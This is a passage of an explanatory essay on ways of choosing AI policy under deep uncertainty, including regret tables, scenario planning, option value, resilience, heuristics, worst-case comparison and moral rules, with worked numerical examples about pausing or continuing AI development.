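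The choice of which futures to include matters just as much. People who are sure that rivals would never cooperate will delete the middle column, which leaves continuing with no regret. They are making the same forecast as someone who gives a slowdown almost no chance of holding in the break-even formula.

Adding an option can also change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Suppose a worldwide ban would have an 80% chance of success if rivals cooperate, 60% if alignment is easy and 10% if rivals defect. Its largest regret is 30, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But adding it raises the conditional plan's regret in the middle column to 18, while the largest regret for slowing down stays at 10. The rule now favors slowing down, even though neither plan has changed.

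Other rules lead to different choices. Someone who compares only the lowest figure in each row should continue, since continuing never falls below 40%. Someone who counts the futures in which each strategy does best should also continue, because continuing does best in two of the three. If all three futures are equally likely, the conditional plan has the best average, at 62.7%, against 61.7% for slowing down and 56.7% for continuing.

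Lempert and colleagues note that minimax regret can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster, and that members of a group can manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs. They use regret mainly to find a plan's weaknesses, and leave people to decide which weaknesses they can accept.

### Scenario planning for AI

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, recommends *scenario planning* in a post on the EA Forum. The group thinks neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters have predicted AI reliably, so people should test each strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one. It builds these scenarios by combining possible outcomes of a few important unknowns. For example, human-level AI might arrive in about 5 years, in about 20 years or not in the foreseeable future, and making it safe might be easy, moderately hard or extremely hard, which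 gives nine scenarios.

The number of possible futures grows quickly as people add unknowns. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which the unknowns about AI combined into 486 possible futures. The researchers couldn't examine them all, so they mostly considered one unknown at a time, which can hide important combinations. For example, someone might generally prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, but prefer the earlier date if making it safe is easy, because people would get the benefits sooner.

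Another team started with 14 unknowns, which produced more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented the experts' forecasts. This left few enough scenarios to think through, but it relied on the kind of forecast that scenario planning was supposed to supplement. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are useful predictions only if the experts' forecasts are.

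Convergence Analysis also recommends describing how the world might avoid catastrophe and asking whether that success would last. If the world reduced the risk of catastrophe to 1% a year and kept it there, the chance of catastrophe within a century would still be about 63%. But a claim that some institution would keep reducing the risk for a century is itself a very long-range forecast.

Most strategies will succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, and Convergence Analysis accepts that people must then judge which scenarios are more likely. Scenario planning can show how precise that judgement needs to be. In the regret table, the conditional plan is 22 points better than continuing if alignment is hard and rivals cooperate, and 2 points worse in the other two futures. If *p* is the probability of the cooperative future, the conditional plan has the better average when

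22p > 2(1 − p)

which holds if *p* is above about 8%. A forecaster who can say only that *p* is between 20% and 60% knows enough to reject continuing. But that forecaster can't yet choose between the conditional plan and an unconditional slowdown. If the other two futures are equally likely, the unconditional one is better when *p* is above about 41%.

### Keeping options open

A government that expects to learn more may prefer to wait. *Option value* is what people gain by being able to choose later, when they know more. Suppose the three futures in the regret table are equally likely, and a government could find out which one it was in before choosing. It would slow down only if alignment was hard and rivals would cooperate, and otherwise continue. Its average chance of a good outcome would be

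(90 + 70 + 40) / 3 = 66.7%

which is 4 points better than adopting the conditional plan now.

The government may also lose the option while it waits. By the time it learns that alignment is hard, rivals may have caught up, or dangerous systems may be on so many computers that nobody can restrict them. If the chance of this is *d*, the government loses 30 points in the middle future with probability *d*, and its average falls to 66.7 − 10*d*. When *d* is above 40%, it should adopt the conditional plan at once. So anyone who recommends waiting needs to forecast whether the evidence will arrive while the government can still act on it.

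Supporters and opponents of an AI pause both say they are keeping options open. Supporters point out that governments can lift a pause, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Opponents answer that a country may never regain a lead it has given up, and that some temporary bans have become permanent. Each side has to predict which of these losses would be harder to reverse.

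Even a preparatory step, such as registering AI chips, requires a prediction about how later governments would use it. A government could use the register to enforce a slowdown or leave it unused, so registration seems to keep both choices open. But a state that gains the power to shut down any data centre may not give that power up.

### Recovering from mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, favour *resilience* in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A resilient society limits the damage when something goes wrong and recovers afterwards. More secure software, for example, helps against criminals, hostile states and runaway AI agents, and people can install it without predicting which will attack first. Lempert and colleagues consider resilience closely related to robustness, though ecologists usually use "resilience" for a property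 of a system and decision analysts use "robustness" to compare strategies.

Resilience requires less foresight than a plan to block one particular danger. It still assumes that something will survive to recover, and that defences will improve about as fast as attacks. Suppose ordinary AI accidents cause 10 units of harm a year, and better defences would halve this. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that causes 100,000 units of harm. That adds an average of 100 units a year, and the defences might do nothing to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can know the probability of such a disaster. But a government that relies on resilience alone is acting as if that probability were very small.

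A government could pursue both resilience and restrictions, for example by securing its hospitals' computers and limiting the training of dangerous models. The two conflict more when restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this would create single points of failure, while people who fear an irreversible disaster may think a few companies are easier to inspect than thousands. Both views involve a forecast about whether AI would be safer in the hands of a few companies or many.

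### Simple rules of thumb

The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argue in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020) that people who can't foresee the distant effects of everyday decisions may be rational to use *heuristics*, simple procedures that ignore much of the available information. Collecting more information takes effort, and including unreliable information can make decisions worse.

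Suppose plan A does 4 points better than plan B in the next few years. Their distant effects also differ, by an unknown amount that is equally likely to favour either plan and has a standard deviation of 5 points. An estimate of this distant difference has an error with a standard deviation of 20 points. Assume the difference and the error both follow bell curves. Someone who ignores the distant effects and picks A will then choose the better plan overall about 79% of the time, compared with about 60% for someone who adds the estimate to the 4 points and picks the plan favoured by the total.

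However, if distant differences have a standard deviation of 50 points instead of 5, the simple rule is right only about 53% of the time, while following the estimate is right about 88% of the time. So someone who ignores distant effects is assuming that they are usually small compared with the errors in estimating them. Thorstad and Mogensen were writing mainly about ordinary choices, for which people have some record of which heuristics work. People have no such record for AI strategies, and they argue about the long-range effects of these strategies because those effects could be enormous.

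### Comparing worst cases

DiGiovanni's rule lets us prefer one strategy only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable weighting. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a 2026 response on the EA Forum, proposes comparing the worst case of each option instead. In its example, a patient should take a medicine because the worst case with it is a longer and more painful hospital stay, while the worst case without it is death. The response adds that we should judge worst cases by how bad they are, not by how many we can list.

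This works only because the writer assumes that the medicine can't kill, but many medicines can cause a fatal reaction in rare cases. The worst case is then death either way, and a sensible patient would ask which choice is more likely to lead to it. Comparing only worst cases ignores those probabilities, which are the most useful information available.

The same problem arises when the writer discusses AI. Companies might deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices what is wrong with it if there is no pause. Reckless developers might still do this during a pause, and careful companies might then release all their accumulated work at once. The writer concedes that the worst cases with and without a pause are equally bad.

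The writer suggests asking how much people could improve each plan's worst case before more effort stops helping, and calls that point the "floor". During continued development, people could test and monitor models and release them in stages. During a pause, they could build better safety tools and negotiate agreements. This is a useful way to find improvements to both plans. But judging which plan has the better floor requires predicting how well the tests, tools and agreements would work, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about.

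### Moral rules instead of calculation

Some people rule out certain actions however good the predicted results are. One reason is that a clever person can produce a prediction to support almost anything. In *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes judging a style of argument by how hard it would be to misuse it to defend something you had already decided to do for other reasons. If it is easy, he gives the argument little weight, because an argument that can justify anything is no reason to choose one action over another.

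For example, a company might argue that it must build advanced AI first because its rivals are less careful. Any rival could make the same argument. If four companies each claim to be the most careful, at least three are wrong, and an outsider can't tell which from the argument alone. Calculations about the distant future can fail the test too. In DiGiovanni's example of AI control research, changing a single assumed value turned a benefit into a harm.

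An argument that fails Buterin's test may still have a true conclusion, since one of the four companies may really be the most careful. The test can't identify that company, but it is a reason to demand evidence that the other three couldn't also produce, such as the results of outside audits.

Buterin recommends holding firm principles that override ingenious reasoning, and avoiding incentives that distort one's judgement. He advises AI safety researchers not to work for a company that speeds up progress towards the most advanced fully autonomous AI. If they follow this advice, their salaries won't depend on believing that such a company's strategy is wise.

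Alexander asks where such rules come from in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). A *deontological bar* is a rule that a person won't break even to bring about good results. His example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. People who think an assassination would save lives are often wrong about the consequences. Some may be right, but many more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are. Since nobody can reliably tell whether they are one of the exceptions, he thinks the only stable arrangement is for everyone to obey the rule.

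Suppose that of every ten people who are sure breaking a rule would help, one is right and would do 10 units of good, while the other nine would each do 5 units of harm. If all ten follow the rule, the world loses 10 units of good but avoids 45 units of harm. This reasoning is also a forecast, but it is about what usually happens when people break the rule, and history provides far more evidence about that than about the results of one unusual case.

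Alexander finds it hard to say which rules qualify. He considers doing only what would be good if everyone did it, but Ukraine would then have to abolish its army. He also considers never being the first to break a norm that most people follow, but that would allow him to spread misinformation on his blog, because plenty of people online already do. He settles on not doing anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless others already break the norm in a way that would make him lose by keeping it. But he can't say how large the loss must be.

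Alexander applies this to a dispute within AI safety. Some people want to help the least irresponsible AI company win the race. Their critics suspect there is a bar against supporting a company whose product has, say, an 80% chance of causing disaster, even if its rival's has a 90% chance. Others want to campaign for a pause. Their critics suspect there is a bar against mass politics that needs shallow slogans and unsavoury allies, and may attract violent people. He concludes that neither group is breaking a bar at present, because so many people already support AI companies and campaign in this way. His test has a serious weakness, because he admits that his reasoning about the companies would also excuse a concentration camp guard who was slightly less brutal than the others.

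One objection to moral rules is that they may forbid the better path. If careful researchers all follow Buterin's advice, the leading companies may be left with people who care less about safety. Alexander himself opposes asking AI company employees to quit on their own, for much the same reason. Judged by results, someone who could see that joining a company would prevent a disaster would be wrong to stay away.

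Defenders of rules can reply that we know about this exception only because the example tells us the result in advance. Real researchers have to predict whether their presence will make the company safer, and being paid well to work there gives them a reason to believe it will. The reply is convincing for rules against killing and fraud, because many people have broken those rules for supposedly good ends, and the results are well known. It is less convincing for a rule against working at AI companies, because people still disagree about what safety researchers achieve there. To show that this rule does more good than harm, its defenders need evidence of how such companies behave with and without safety researchers.

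Some people think killing or deceiving people is wrong even when it would have the best results, so they don't need a forecast to reject a plan that requires either. They could rule out a pivotal act that relied on sabotage and threats, or a treaty that a government intended to break. But people could slow AI down through an honest agreement, or keep developing it under existing laws, without killing or deceiving anyone. Those who hold this view still need some other reason to choose between these two strategies.
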